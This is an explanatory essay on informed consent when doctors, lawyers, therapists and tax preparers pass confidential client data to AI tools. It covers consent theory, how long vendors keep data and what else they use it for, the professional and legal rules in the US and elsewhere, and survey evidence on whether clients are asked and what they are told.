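# Informed consent as a safeguard when professionals use AI on confidential data

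## What informed consent is and what happens to data given to an AI tool

Informed consent is permission from a person who has the relevant facts, understands them and is free to refuse. The idea comes from medicine and research on human subjects, where it limits what others may do to a person's body. Doctors, therapists, lawyers and tax preparers now pass confidential information about their clients (including patients) to artificial intelligence (AI) tools run by outside companies, and many professional rules require the client's informed consent first. About 30 per cent of US doctors already use an AI scribe, software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's notes, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026). Whether consent protects these clients depends on what giving it involves and where the data go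 afterwards.

### The elements of consent

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied how a New York medical centre asked patients about AI scribes, also called ambient documentation. They name four core elements of consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. Disclosure means the professional explains what will happen and what the risks are, and comprehension means the client understands the explanation. A choice is voluntary if nobody forces or engineers it, and authorisation means giving permission. Many lists add competence, the ability to make the decision. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, describe competence as a gatekeeper because it determines whom a professional should ask.

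Courts required consent to medical treatment long before the term "informed consent" was used. In Schloendorff v. New York Hospital (1914), the court based the doctor's duty to obtain consent on the patient's right of self-determination. The encyclopedia entry *History of Informed Consent* traces the word "informed" to Salgo v. Leland Stanford (1957), in which the court held that doctors must also disclose risks and alternatives. In Natanson v. Kline (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court treated a doctor's failure to explain as negligence. Earlier plaintiffs had sued for battery, which is unlawful touching.

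In research, the Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after the trials over Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The US Public Health Service nevertheless continued its Tuskegee study, which had followed African-American men with untreated syphilis since the early 1930s. The researchers told the men only that they were receiving free treatment for "bad blood". A government panel did not examine the study until 1972, the year serious discussion of informed consent began.

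Because so much of this history took place in malpractice suits, doctors came to think of consent mainly as something they tell patients. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 survey that asked US physicians what the term meant. Only 26 per cent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement. On a related question, 9 per cent mentioned the patient making a choice.

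### An act and a procedure

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings. The first is an act by a person, which they call an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives one by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and while substantially free of control by others. They deliberately leave disclosure out of this definition because it matters as a means to understanding, and a physician who needs an operation may fully understand it without hearing an explanation. Authorising also requires more than going along. A child who submits to a school principal's spanking gives no permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

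Informed consent in the other, institutional sense is a procedure. It is effective if it satisfies the rules that the hospital, regulator or court applies, such as requirements for a signature, a witness, a waiting period or a minimum age. These rules mostly regulate the person who asks for consent, because an institution can monitor that person's conduct far more easily than a patient's state of mind.

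A person can authorise a procedure without giving legally effective consent, and vice versa. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought, gives a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is ineffective. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

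An AI scribe can produce the same mismatch. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) describe an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. XY therefore declines, on the clinic's form, to have the visit recorded. At the visit, a medical assistant says that most patients consent. The doctor explains that the notes now depend on the tool and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, the recording starts, and XY never asks the question. XY's agreement satisfies the clinic's procedure, but it is hard to regard it as an autonomous authorisation.

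Faden and Beauchamp argue that institutional consent rules should be judged against the personal act of authorisation. They compare sets of rules rather than setting a minimum percentage of signatures that must reflect real authorisation. Other things being equal, the better set produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer genuine ones and accepts fewer that are not genuine. They acknowledge that rules also take up clinicians' time and can affect patients' welfare, and they leave open whether minimal-risk procedures need consent at all. In their analysis, a person who authorises something also assumes some of the responsibility for it. This bears on professionals' motives, because an institution can have a reason to want the signature that has little to do with whether the patient understood.

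### A recorded consultation

Pelletier, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation*, describe the path of the data at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio, where 84 clinicians used Abridge's AI scribe for 31,931 appointments between June 2024 and February 2025. After the parent or other caregiver consented aloud and the child agreed, the clinician began recording on a personal smartphone, which kept no copy. The phone sent encrypted audio to cloud servers in the United States, where speech recognition software produced a transcript and a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, turned the transcript into a draft note. The clinician corrected the draft in Abridge's web portal and transferred it to the hospital's electronic record.

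Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains that some products store a recording before transcribing it, while others process the sound as it arrives. Either way, the microphone picks up everything anyone in the room says. Patients talk about spouses, children and friends, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026) points out that those people have not agreed to any of this. The software may also get the words right but the speaker wrong, so that a doctor's question is recorded as a patient's statement. If the clinician misses the error, it stays in the medical record.

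Once the audio of each visit reaches the server, the vendor holds the recording, a working transcript, the draft and some descriptive data on the patient and the appointment (Physicians Practice, 2026). Encryption protects these files from interception and theft, but the vendor's software needs access to the words to transcribe them. The earliest scribes also sent the recording to a third-party company for human review, a step that newer versions skip, according to Gerke and Simon. The first harm to a client is therefore disclosure to outsiders, whether the vendor's staff, its contractors or a thief. The size of this risk is uncertain. Sharona Hoffman, a law professor quoted in the Oman Observer, does not think scribe data are necessarily more exposed than other medical records. The risk is greater when a doctor uses a scribe without a formal contract, because the vendor is then bound only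 by its own terms of service and not by HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law.

Retention is the period for which a vendor or professional keeps recordings, transcripts and outputs. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days. CPCMG, a medical practice that uses Abridge, deletes them after 30 days. Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, keeps them for up to 90 days and dictated text for 180 days. An internist in the study by Lawrence and colleagues learned from the product team that storage could last up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the technology. The internist said this "didn't make me comfortable". No harmonised standard governs how commercial scribes handle this material, according to *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (2026), which draws on work by Gerke and Simon. In most cases, only the note the clinician approves remains in the medical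 record.

Somebody can demand the other copies for as long as they exist. Kuhn warns that recordings, transcripts, drafts and metadata may become relevant in litigation or regulatory review even though they sit outside the clinical record. A transcript also keeps asides about a marriage or a drug habit that a doctor writing notes by hand leaves out. Of the 103 patients Lawrence and colleagues surveyed, 80 wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

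The last stage is secondary use, which is any use beyond the service to the client. Microsoft uses Dragon Copilot data to improve its AI models after de-identifying the data (removing names and other identifiers) or pseudonymising it (replacing names with codes). CPCMG tells patients that any research or development with their data relies on de-identified data unless they explicitly consent to more. Abridge claims ownership of de-identified material derived from users' recordings, and the right to use it for any lawful business purpose, in its *Patient Terms of Use Agreement*, which covers its app for patients and not the clinician's scribe. HIPAA no longer applies to data that a hospital has properly de-identified. Gerke and Simon doubt that de-identification is enough, because others can re-identify people fairly easily by matching the data against other datasets, and because a voice is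 itself an identifier that takes more sophisticated technology to disguise. A patient may also object to their words being used to train a company's product, even if nobody traces the words back to them.

### A contract in a chatbot

When a lawyer uploads a client's contract to a chatbot and asks for a summary, the file goes to the provider's servers, the model reads it, and the provider keeps both the file and the conversation. Microsoft stores files shared with the consumer version of its Copilot chatbot for up to 18 months, and the user's settings determine whether it may train models on the conversation. The lawyer controls those settings, and neither the client, whose prices and obligations are in the document, nor the other party to the contract can change them. If the provider does train on what users enter, the chatbot is a self-learning tool, and one client's terms could appear in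 an answer to a stranger.

A law firm has more control over retention when it uses workplace versions of AI tools. Microsoft says the firm's retention policies can cover prompts and responses, including those in other companies' products such as ChatGPT Enterprise. Microsoft also shows that administrators can place Copilot conversations on hold, search them and export them for legal needs. This helps a firm meet its obligations in a lawsuit, but it also means an opponent could ask a court to order the firm to hand over a lawyer's questions about a client's weak points. In either profession, contracts and settings can shorten or remove some of the stages that data passes through.

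### What consent would have to do

Consent protects clients by letting them refuse or set limits, which can change what happens to their data or help them avoid a harm. Agreeing without limits does neither, because it allows the recording to start. If a patient asks the doctor to stop recording before describing a drug habit, there is no audio or transcript of that part for a vendor to train on or a court to request.

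For consent to work like this, the client must be asked before the data leave, be told where they will go, understand the answer, be free to refuse, and have their decision followed. The four elements cover the decision itself, but they do not ensure that anyone asks the client or that the professional and the vendor respect the answer. Gerke and Simon cite US v. Hollern, in which patients had signed forms allowing a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment. A criminal conviction under the Federal Wiretap Act followed, so the limits in the forms had legal force, but the recordings had already been misused.

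Informed consent can partly succeed. XY could not in practice refuse the recording, but knowing about it allowed XY to keep the mushrooms out of it by staying silent. But XY also left without medical advice on the symptoms as a result. This choice may not be rare. In the survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 53 of the 103 patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about illicit activity if the tool was on.

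Protecting people from harm is also only one reason to ask for their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, by Nir Eyal, distinguishes it from several others, including trust, personal integrity and autonomy, which has been the dominant justification since the 1970s. The standard case is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. Respect for the patient's authority over their own life seems to explain why doctors must accept the refusal, while concern for the patient's health cannot. By the same reasoning, a client whose confidential conversation helped to train a vendor's model without permission has a complaint even if no harm results.

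Eyal doubts that autonomy fully explains why consent is required. A doctor who examines a patient's testicles without consent commits a serious wrong, while one who studies a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk may commit none, although the two acts interfere about equally with the patient's plans. The sensitivity of what the doctor touches and inspects appears to matter in its own right. The philosopher Judith Thomson argued that touching someone's shoes against their will is a small wrong even when they are not wearing them, which suggests that people's claims over what others touch and inspect extend somewhat beyond the body. If those claims extend to recordings, the need for permission would be stronger for an account of an affair than for a blood pressure reading.

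Respect and protection also differ in how much the client must understand. Some philosophers hold that a professional who explains clearly and offers a real opportunity to decide has done enough, even if the client does not understand the explanation. Faden and Beauchamp's account requires substantial understanding for autonomous authorisation. The more lenient view is plausible as an account of how to treat a person fairly, but it fails as an account of protection, because a client who has misunderstood where a recording goes cannot use the choice to keep it from going there. Evidence that clients seldom understand what they sign would therefore weaken the claim that consent protects them much more than the claim that it respects them.

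## When professionals must ask for consent

Whether a professional must ask for consent before sharing a client's data with an AI service depends on the profession, the country and sometimes the state. Most of the rules predate generative AI. In the US, they come from a duty of confidentiality for lawyers, largely from eavesdropping laws for doctors, and from a 1971 criminal statute for tax preparers. In Europe, the starting point is data protection law, which often discourages professionals from relying on consent.

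### Lawyers and self-learning tools

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct of the American Bar Association (ABA). Under Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent or an exception applies. The relevant exception here is implied authority. A client who hires a lawyer implicitly allows the disclosures that the work requires, so a firm can send documents to an outside copying service without asking each time. It is less clear whether this authority also covers pasting a client's file into an AI tool.

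In Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee required lawyers to get informed consent before entering any information about a client's case into a self-learning tool. Such a tool could reveal the information in an answer to a stranger. The committee thought it risky even when only one firm uses it, because the information could reach a colleague who is supposed to be walled off from the case because of a conflict of interest, or one who passes it to another client without knowing where it came from. For other tools the committee set no fixed rule. The lawyer must judge how likely it is that outsiders will see the information, given the client, the case, the task and the tool. A lawyer who enters nothing about the client, for instance when asking for general ideas, does not need consent.

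The committee also said that lawyers must tell the client why they are using the tool, what kinds of client information it will expose, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool helps the case. The Illinois ARDC, which disciplines the state's lawyers, reproduces this list in its guide to AI. If a lawyer wants a self-learning chatbot to summarise a supply contract, the client would need to know that the contract's prices and termination terms will go to the provider, that the chatbot might conceivably reveal them in answer to a competitor's question, and how the summary would help the case.

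The committee rejected boilerplate consent in engagement letters, the contracts clients sign when they hire a lawyer, because a general clause permitting "the use of AI" cannot describe the information or the risk. When the client signs, the lawyer may not know which documents the case will involve or which tool will read them. Even so, the duty mostly concerns the lawyer's explanation. The Model Rules define informed consent as agreement after the lawyer has given adequate information about the risks and the reasonable alternatives. Under the official commentary, the lawyer should make reasonable efforts to inform the client but does not have to test whether the client has understood. However, a lawyer who does not personally inform the client bears the risk that the consent is invalid.

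A lawyer's duty to tell a client about AI use is separate from the duty to ask permission. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must disclose the use of AI if the client asks, if it affects the fee, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as whether to settle. The duty to disclose can apply even if no confidential information goes into the tool.

### Tools that do not train on inputs

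A firm can avoid the ABA's fixed rule by buying a product whose provider promises not to train on the firm's data. State bodies disagree mostly about these products. All of the bodies are interpreting existing duties, and their guidance has limited force. ABA formal opinions are persuasive but not binding, as Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes, and Florida labels its ethics opinions advisory.

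The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) recommends that lawyers get informed consent before using any third-party generative AI program if this would disclose confidential information. Consent is unnecessary if nothing goes to a third party, as with a system the firm runs itself. The Florida Bar's test is therefore whether information leaves the firm, whereas the ABA's is whether the tool learns. The opinion's main argument for caution concerns self-learning programs, so it does not apply to an outside tool that never trains on inputs. For the remaining risks, the opinion applies the Florida Bar's older advice on cloud storage, which is to check that the provider has an enforceable duty of confidentiality and will report breaches and demands for client data, and to find out whether it keeps the data after the service ends. It does not explain why a lawyer who has made these checks should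 also ask the client. *Before You Prompt* (2026), from the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, nevertheless advises lawyers to get informed consent as well as choose tools whose contracts bar training.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires lawyers to obtain informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security". A vendor's promise not to train on inputs does not rule out these risks, because a product that neither reuses nor shares inputs may still store or transmit them insecurely. Lawyers must find out how the product handles data and may not rely on the vendor's marketing. They do not need consent if they have good grounds to think the tool is safe, but this means that the person who wants to use the tool decides whether to ask.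 The State Bar separately requires lawyers to consider telling clients that they intend to use AI, and to follow any limits that clients set.

The guidance replaced a 2023 version after the California Supreme Court told the State Bar in August 2025 to consider moving its principles into the comments on the conduct rules. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, report that the State Bar's ethics committee proposed changes to the comments on six rules, including confidentiality and communication with clients. Public comment closed on 4 May 2026. The Supreme Court would have to adopt the proposals, which leave the text of the rules unchanged.

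New York's bar associations look at whether a tool protects what lawyers enter. In 2024 the New York City Bar distinguished closed systems, made up of a firm's own protected databases, from systems like ChatGPT that share inputs with third parties, according to the NY Daily Record (2024). The New York State Bar Association's *Justice Meets Algorithms* similarly warns lawyers not to use tools that risk unauthorised disclosure unless the client has given informed consent. The state association's House of Delegates approved fuller guidelines on 31 October 2026. Its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include separate guidelines on disclosure and consent, on recording and transcribing conversations, and on AI agents. They do not amend New York's conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes.

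The Illinois ARDC's advice depends on both the tool and the data. For ordinary confidential information in a business-grade tool, it encourages lawyers to give clients notice and a right to opt out, and it supplies a sample notice. For sensitive personal information, it encourages stronger safeguards, informed consent or both. With public or consumer tools, it considers informed consent generally prudent even if the lawyer has removed identifying details. It also provides a sample consent form, with a warning that clients need authority to consent for everyone whose personal information the lawyer will process. If a file contains sensitive data on third parties, the ARDC suggests asking whether the client has that authority. For example, an employer defending a discrimination claim may not be able to consent on behalf of the employees whose medical records are in the file.

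| Guidance | Tool that may train on inputs | Outside tool that does not train on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Informed consent required | Lawyer assesses the risk case by case |
| Florida Bar | Informed consent recommended | Informed consent recommended if the use discloses confidential information |
| State Bar of California | Informed consent required if the risk to confidentiality or security is material | Same test; weak security can be enough |
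| Illinois ARDC | Consumer tools: informed consent generally prudent | Business-grade tools: notice and opt-out; more for sensitive data |

These differences come from a disagreement about what an AI vendor is. If it resembles a cloud storage company, implied authority and a careful contract should be enough, and asking every client about every product adds little. If sending a file to the vendor is a disclosure that clients would not expect, the lawyer should ask for consent regardless of the contract. The Illinois approach is the most practical for ordinary work because clients who care can object and lawyers do not have to collect signatures from the rest. But it depends on clients reading the notice and the firm being able to switch the tool off. The ARDC expects that some AI features may become impossible to disable as software makers build them into everyday programs, and it tells lawyers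 to rely on stronger safeguards in that case.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to rely on asking first. Opinion 512 is written for a lawyer who decides to enter a particular piece of information, but an agent with access to a firm's email and client files may read thousands of documents that nobody chose to give it. The State Bar of California responds mainly with limits on lawyers, who should restrict the agent's access, monitor it, and keep it from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that Florida is considering its own opinion on agents, which would recommend telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. The opinion would also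 have lawyers warn clients that their own chats with an outside AI provider may not be privileged, meaning that an opponent could obtain them. An ethics committee of the Florida Bar was due to vote on the draft in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in spring.

### Recording a conversation

When a professional records a client, eavesdropping law applies as well. The US Wiretap Act requires only one-party consent, so anyone taking part in a conversation may record it without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Most states follow the same approach, so in much of the country recording law allows a doctor to run an AI scribe without the patient's knowledge. Federal health privacy law also lets a clinic share the recording with a contracted vendor without the patient's permission.

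About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, have all-party consent laws, which make it unlawful to record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees. In an exam room, that includes a spouse or an interpreter. Lists of these states vary because some statutes treat telephone calls and face-to-face conversations differently. When a video call crosses state lines, it is safest to follow the stricter law.

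Even these laws can require less than the phrase "all-party consent" suggests. In Washington, a person obtains consent by announcing to the others that recording is about to begin, as long as the announcement is also recorded. In Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney (2006), the California Supreme Court explained that a business could comply by telling callers at the start that it was recording, since anyone who objected could hang up. A patient in pain, halfway through an appointment, cannot leave as easily. The laws regulate the act of recording, so they do not require a doctor to explain how long the vendor will keep the audio or whether it will train on the transcript, and they do not cover a doctor who types a patient's history into a chatbot. Clients have still sued under them over AI recordings.

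Professional rules on consent are sometimes stricter than the law. New York law requires only one party's consent to record a call, but the state's lawyers may not record calls with clients unless the clients consent, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege*. Under the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026), lawyers may also use AI, with permission, to record and summarise conversations with people who are not clients, but the association cautioned that this will not always be wise, as Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* reports.

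### Notice or permission for AI scribes

Outside the United States, health authorities have addressed AI scribes more directly. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems. Thirteen dealt specifically with scribes, and the other 61 covered related matters such as privacy, medical devices and public-sector AI. The documents often addressed transparency but were uneven on consent.

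NHS England tells organisations adopting AI scribes to be transparent about how they use and share information. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care lets providers tell patients about the tools through waiting-room posters, registration forms and booking information. A poster informs patients but does not ask for their consent. By contrast, the Saskatchewan privacy commissioner's checklist calls for a protocol for obtaining and documenting "express written consent", and includes a question about whether staff are available to take notes by hand if a patient declines. Alberta's medical regulator does not recommend implied consent (inferring agreement from a patient's behaviour) for AI tools in patient care, including scribes. The Medical Council of New Zealand requires informed consent when a doctor uses AI to record a consultation.

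Atiku finds the stronger requirements mainly in guidance from privacy and professional regulators. This may be because health systems want to introduce the technology, while the regulators are responsible for patients' privacy or doctors' conduct. Exceptions include Health PEI, the health authority of Prince Edward Island, which gives staff a script telling patients "you can say no", and Manitoba's health system, which lets patients withdraw or change their consent later.

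These documents also differ in authority, so the contrast between countries is less sharp than it looks. Alberta's and New Zealand's statements come from regulators that can discipline doctors, but Saskatchewan's is a checklist. Australian clinicians have more than the Australian Commission's posters to consider, because Ahpra, the national body that regulates health practitioners, advises that AI scribes will generally require the patient's informed consent. Atiku left out guidance from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal Australasian College of Physicians, which doctors may well follow. A single researcher did all the coding. On rechecking, Atiku removed 344 of the original 714 code assignments, which suggests that the first pass applied codes too loosely and the final version was more careful. The analysis is good evidence of what officials have written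 about consent, but it does not show what happens in clinics.

### Therapists in Illinois

Illinois requires licensed therapists to get a client's consent before using AI for support tasks, such as preparing notes, in sessions that they record or transcribe. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, the therapist must tell the client in writing, before the client consents, that they will use AI and for what specific purpose.

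The statute defines consent as an explicit written agreement, on paper or electronic, that the client gives freely and can revoke. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count, nor does closing a pop-up or agreeing because of deception. These exclusions resemble the ABA committee's objection to boilerplate, but they are law, and the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

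The law is stricter about the form of the notice than about its content. A therapist can comply without naming the vendor, explaining how long the vendor keeps the audio or mentioning secondary use. This consent requirement also does not apply to a therapist who writes up a session from memory and pastes the text into a chatbot, although the ordinary duty of confidentiality does. Even with a client's signed consent, a therapist may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations, detect a client's emotions or make therapeutic decisions independently.

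### Tax preparers and section 7216

Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime for a tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information, or to use it for anything except preparing the return, unless the law permits it or the client consents. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and the maximum fine is much higher in cases linked to identity theft.

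Tax preparers may need a client's consent to use an AI tool, depending on who receives the data, where the recipient is and what the tool does. Treasury regulations count companies that make tax preparation software as preparers. A preparer in the United States may send return information to another preparer in the country without consent if the recipient only assists and makes no "substantive determinations" that affect the tax owed. Software on US servers that copies figures from a wage statement into a return probably fits this exception. A tool that decides whether a home office is deductible may not, because it applies the law to the client's facts. A general-purpose chatbot also fits the exception poorly, since its maker may not be in the tax business. Sending the data to a preparer abroad requires consent. The Treasury wrote these regulations before generative AI, so applying them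 to it takes some interpretation.

When a tax preparer needs consent to disclose a client's information, the preparer must get it before the disclosure. The client must sign and date a document that names the preparer and the recipient and identifies the information and the purpose. For individual taxpayers, Revenue Procedure 2013-14 requires specific wording, including a warning that federal law may not protect the information after disclosure and a statement that consent lasts one year unless the client chooses another period. If the client refuses a disclosure unrelated to preparing the return, the preparer may not ask again for a substantially similar purpose.

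The required text also tells clients that they need not sign to receive the service, and that consent is invalid if the preparer made it a condition of service. In an exception that matters for AI, the firm may refuse to serve clients who do not sign, or charge them more, if the recipient is another preparer helping with the return. The required text then changes to say so. Clients therefore have a stronger right to refuse when a firm wants their data for marketing than when an outside service will help produce the return.

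### Consent under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The organisation must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Consent is unlikely to be free if the person would suffer for refusing, or if they must agree to unnecessary processing to receive a service.

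Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, however. The others include performing a contract, carrying out a public task and pursuing legitimate interests. Health data need a further justification because the GDPR generally prohibits processing them. The prohibition is lifted if the patient explicitly consents, or if the processing is necessary to provide health care and the people handling the data are bound by professional secrecy. Public hospitals usually combine the health care exception with the public task ground. The United Kingdom kept the same structure after leaving the EU, so NHS bodies can use an AI scribe without consent under data protection law. England also has a separate duty of medical confidentiality, under which NHS bodies normally treat patients as having implicitly agreed to the sharing their own care requires. NHS England emphasises transparency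 because of this legal position.

There are reasons for the exemption beyond convenience. A patient who needs treatment cannot easily refuse the hospital, so their agreement may not be free. Withdrawing consent would also be awkward, because a hospital must keep medical records whatever the patient later decides. If an organisation would go ahead regardless of the answer, asking for consent misleads the person about how much control they have. Canadian and New Zealand regulators also worry about patients' vulnerability, but they respond by requiring a clearer request for consent. Their position makes most sense for a tool that a clinic can do without, such as one that records conversations, because a hospital can keep the records it needs for treatment without it.

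Patients keep other rights when an organisation relies on grounds other than consent. The organisation must tell them what it does with their data. They can object to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests, although the organisation may override the objection if it has compelling reasons. Large-scale use of health data also calls for a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks before the use begins. The health care ground does not cover every use a vendor might make of the data. A company that uses recordings to improve its own product is pursuing its own purpose, so it becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own justification, which for identifiable health data will often be explicit consent.

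## Whether clients are asked and what they are told

Consent rules protect clients only if professionals follow them. The few studies of compliance rely mostly on professionals' own accounts. Professionals who ask for consent often describe the tool in a sentence or two, partly because many know little more about it themselves.

### Whether professionals ask

Ballantyne, Style and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI scribes in New Zealand primary care consultations*, surveyed 197 general practitioners (GPs) and other primary care staff in February and March 2024, before the country's medical regulator had issued guidance on AI. Seventy had tried a scribe, and 35 said they got patients' consent, which was 59 per cent of those who answered the question. This figure may be slightly low, because only 53 respondents said they had used a scribe with a patient, so a few of those who reported no consent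 may have had no patient to ask. Even among those 53, a third did not ask. The sample was small and self-selected, and practice may have changed since.

One respondent expected doctors to stop asking permission to use AI scribes as the tools became common, because they do not ask permission to use a computer during an appointment. But a doctor's computer does not normally send the whole conversation to an outside company.

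The 17 Toronto-area family doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* seem to have taken the request more seriously. Some worked under rules that required it, and others felt an ethical duty to tell patients. One doctor usually did not mention the scribe at very sensitive appointments if they had not used it with that patient before, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. The doctor appears not to have recorded these visits, since the researchers treat them as visits without a scribe and worry that the patients will end up with less complete records. Some clinicians in the New York study by Lawrence and colleagues also used a "gut feeling" to identify patients who would dislike the tool. When a doctor decides this for a patient, the vendor does not receive the conversation, but the patient has no say in the decision.

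A rule that requires consent does not guarantee that clinicians ask for it. Kaiser Permanente, the largest non-profit health care organisation in the US, requires its clinicians to get consent before they use Abridge's AI scribe. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser, was also a patient there, and her doctor told her that the scribe would be on without asking for her consent, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). The doctor stopped the recording only after she objected. One case cannot show how common this is, but a patient who did not know about the rule might well have said nothing.

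### What clients of law firms know

Many business clients do not know whether their law firms use AI. Warren (2026), in *The great AI disconnect*, reports that 68 per cent of corporate legal staff could not say. The figure comes from the survey for the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), which covered 1,514 professionals in 27 countries in late 2025. In the same survey, 60 per cent of corporate tax staff did not know whether their outside tax firms used AI. Thomson Reuters drew the sample from its own lists and excluded people unfamiliar with AI, so clients in general may know even less. Similarly, 59 per cent of in-house respondents to a 2025 Association of Corporate Counsel survey did not know whether their outside lawyers used generative AI on their cases, according to ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap*.

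These figures do not prove that firms broke any rules, because some firms may not use AI and others may use it in ways that require neither consent nor disclosure. But these clients are lawyers and tax specialists who know what to ask, and they still do not always get a clear answer. A British corporate tax director told the Thomson Reuters Institute that firms answer "Yes, no, well sometimes... we don't know". A US chief legal officer found firms reluctant to discuss the subject. About three-quarters of respondents at law firms and in corporate legal departments think the firm should raise it, so many clients are probably waiting for firms to do so.

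Individual clients seem to hear even less. The Law Gazette reported on a 2026 survey by Clio, a legal software company, of more than 500 legal professionals and 500 members of the public in the UK and Ireland. While 81 per cent of firms said they disclosed AI use to clients at least occasionally, only 7 per cent of clients recalled a lawyer telling them. Both figures could be accurate, since a firm that tells one client in twenty does so "at least occasionally". Also, 70 per cent of the professionals had adopted AI tools within the past year, so some clients' cases may have ended before their lawyers used any, and some clients will have forgotten being told. Even so, if lawyers were routinely telling clients in a way they noticed, more than 7 per cent would probably remember it.

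### Short and long descriptions

In the New Zealand survey, most doctors who asked for consent gave a spoken description of one or two sentences at the start of the appointment. A minority used a sign on the wall, an information sheet or a written form. The *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement* from the University of Calgary's Cumming School of Medicine is an example of a spoken request. The doctor begins by saying that an approved AI scribe will help draft the note so that the doctor can pay more attention to the conversation. The school tells users to adapt the wording to whether the tool processes audio temporarily, stores it or deletes it, so a doctor has to find out which applies.

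Lawrence and colleagues found that patients' answers to a consent request depend on how much it tells them. At NYU Langone Health, they emailed 34 clinicians who had taken part in an early trial of scribes, and 18 agreed to let researchers watch them at work and interview them afterwards. To protect patients' privacy, the team recruited patients separately through Dscout, an app for paid research. It enrolled 103 patients who had attended NYU Langone and said they had encountered a scribe there, and paid each of them $30 for a 60-minute survey.

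After a basic description of the scribe, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6 per cent) consented. When the description added details about the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 patients (55.3 per cent) consented. That was 27 fewer patients, a drop of about a third.

These were probably answers to a hypothetical question, not decisions made in front of a doctor. Lawrence and colleagues do not explain exactly how they obtained the two figures, but their survey included hypothetical scenarios about consent. Both percentages are out of all 103 patients, which suggests that the same people responded to both descriptions. Someone who reads a short description and then a longer one may suspect that the researchers added the details because those details are worrying. Randomly assigning each patient to one description would have avoided this. It is also easier to refuse in an app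 than in person, and Kaiser researchers reported that fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients declined in a programme that used signs or spoken explanations.

The sample was also unusual, in that 84 of the 103 patients had at least finished college and nearly half reported household incomes of at least $100,000. The sample could have biased the result in either direction. Educated patients may react more strongly to details about data storage, but people who sign up to a research app may be more relaxed than most about sharing information. The longer description added several facts at once, so it is also unclear which of them put patients off.

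Another answer in the survey suggests that the companies' role mattered. Lawrence and colleagues found that 61 patients did not want their data shared with the scribe's vendor. Since 84 had agreed to the scribe after the short description, at least 42 must have accepted it while objecting to this sharing. Even after the longer description, at least 15 were in this position. Some may have objected only to sharing beyond what the service needs. But a cloud-based scribe has to send the audio to the vendor, so for the others, accepting the scribe led to the sharing they did not want.

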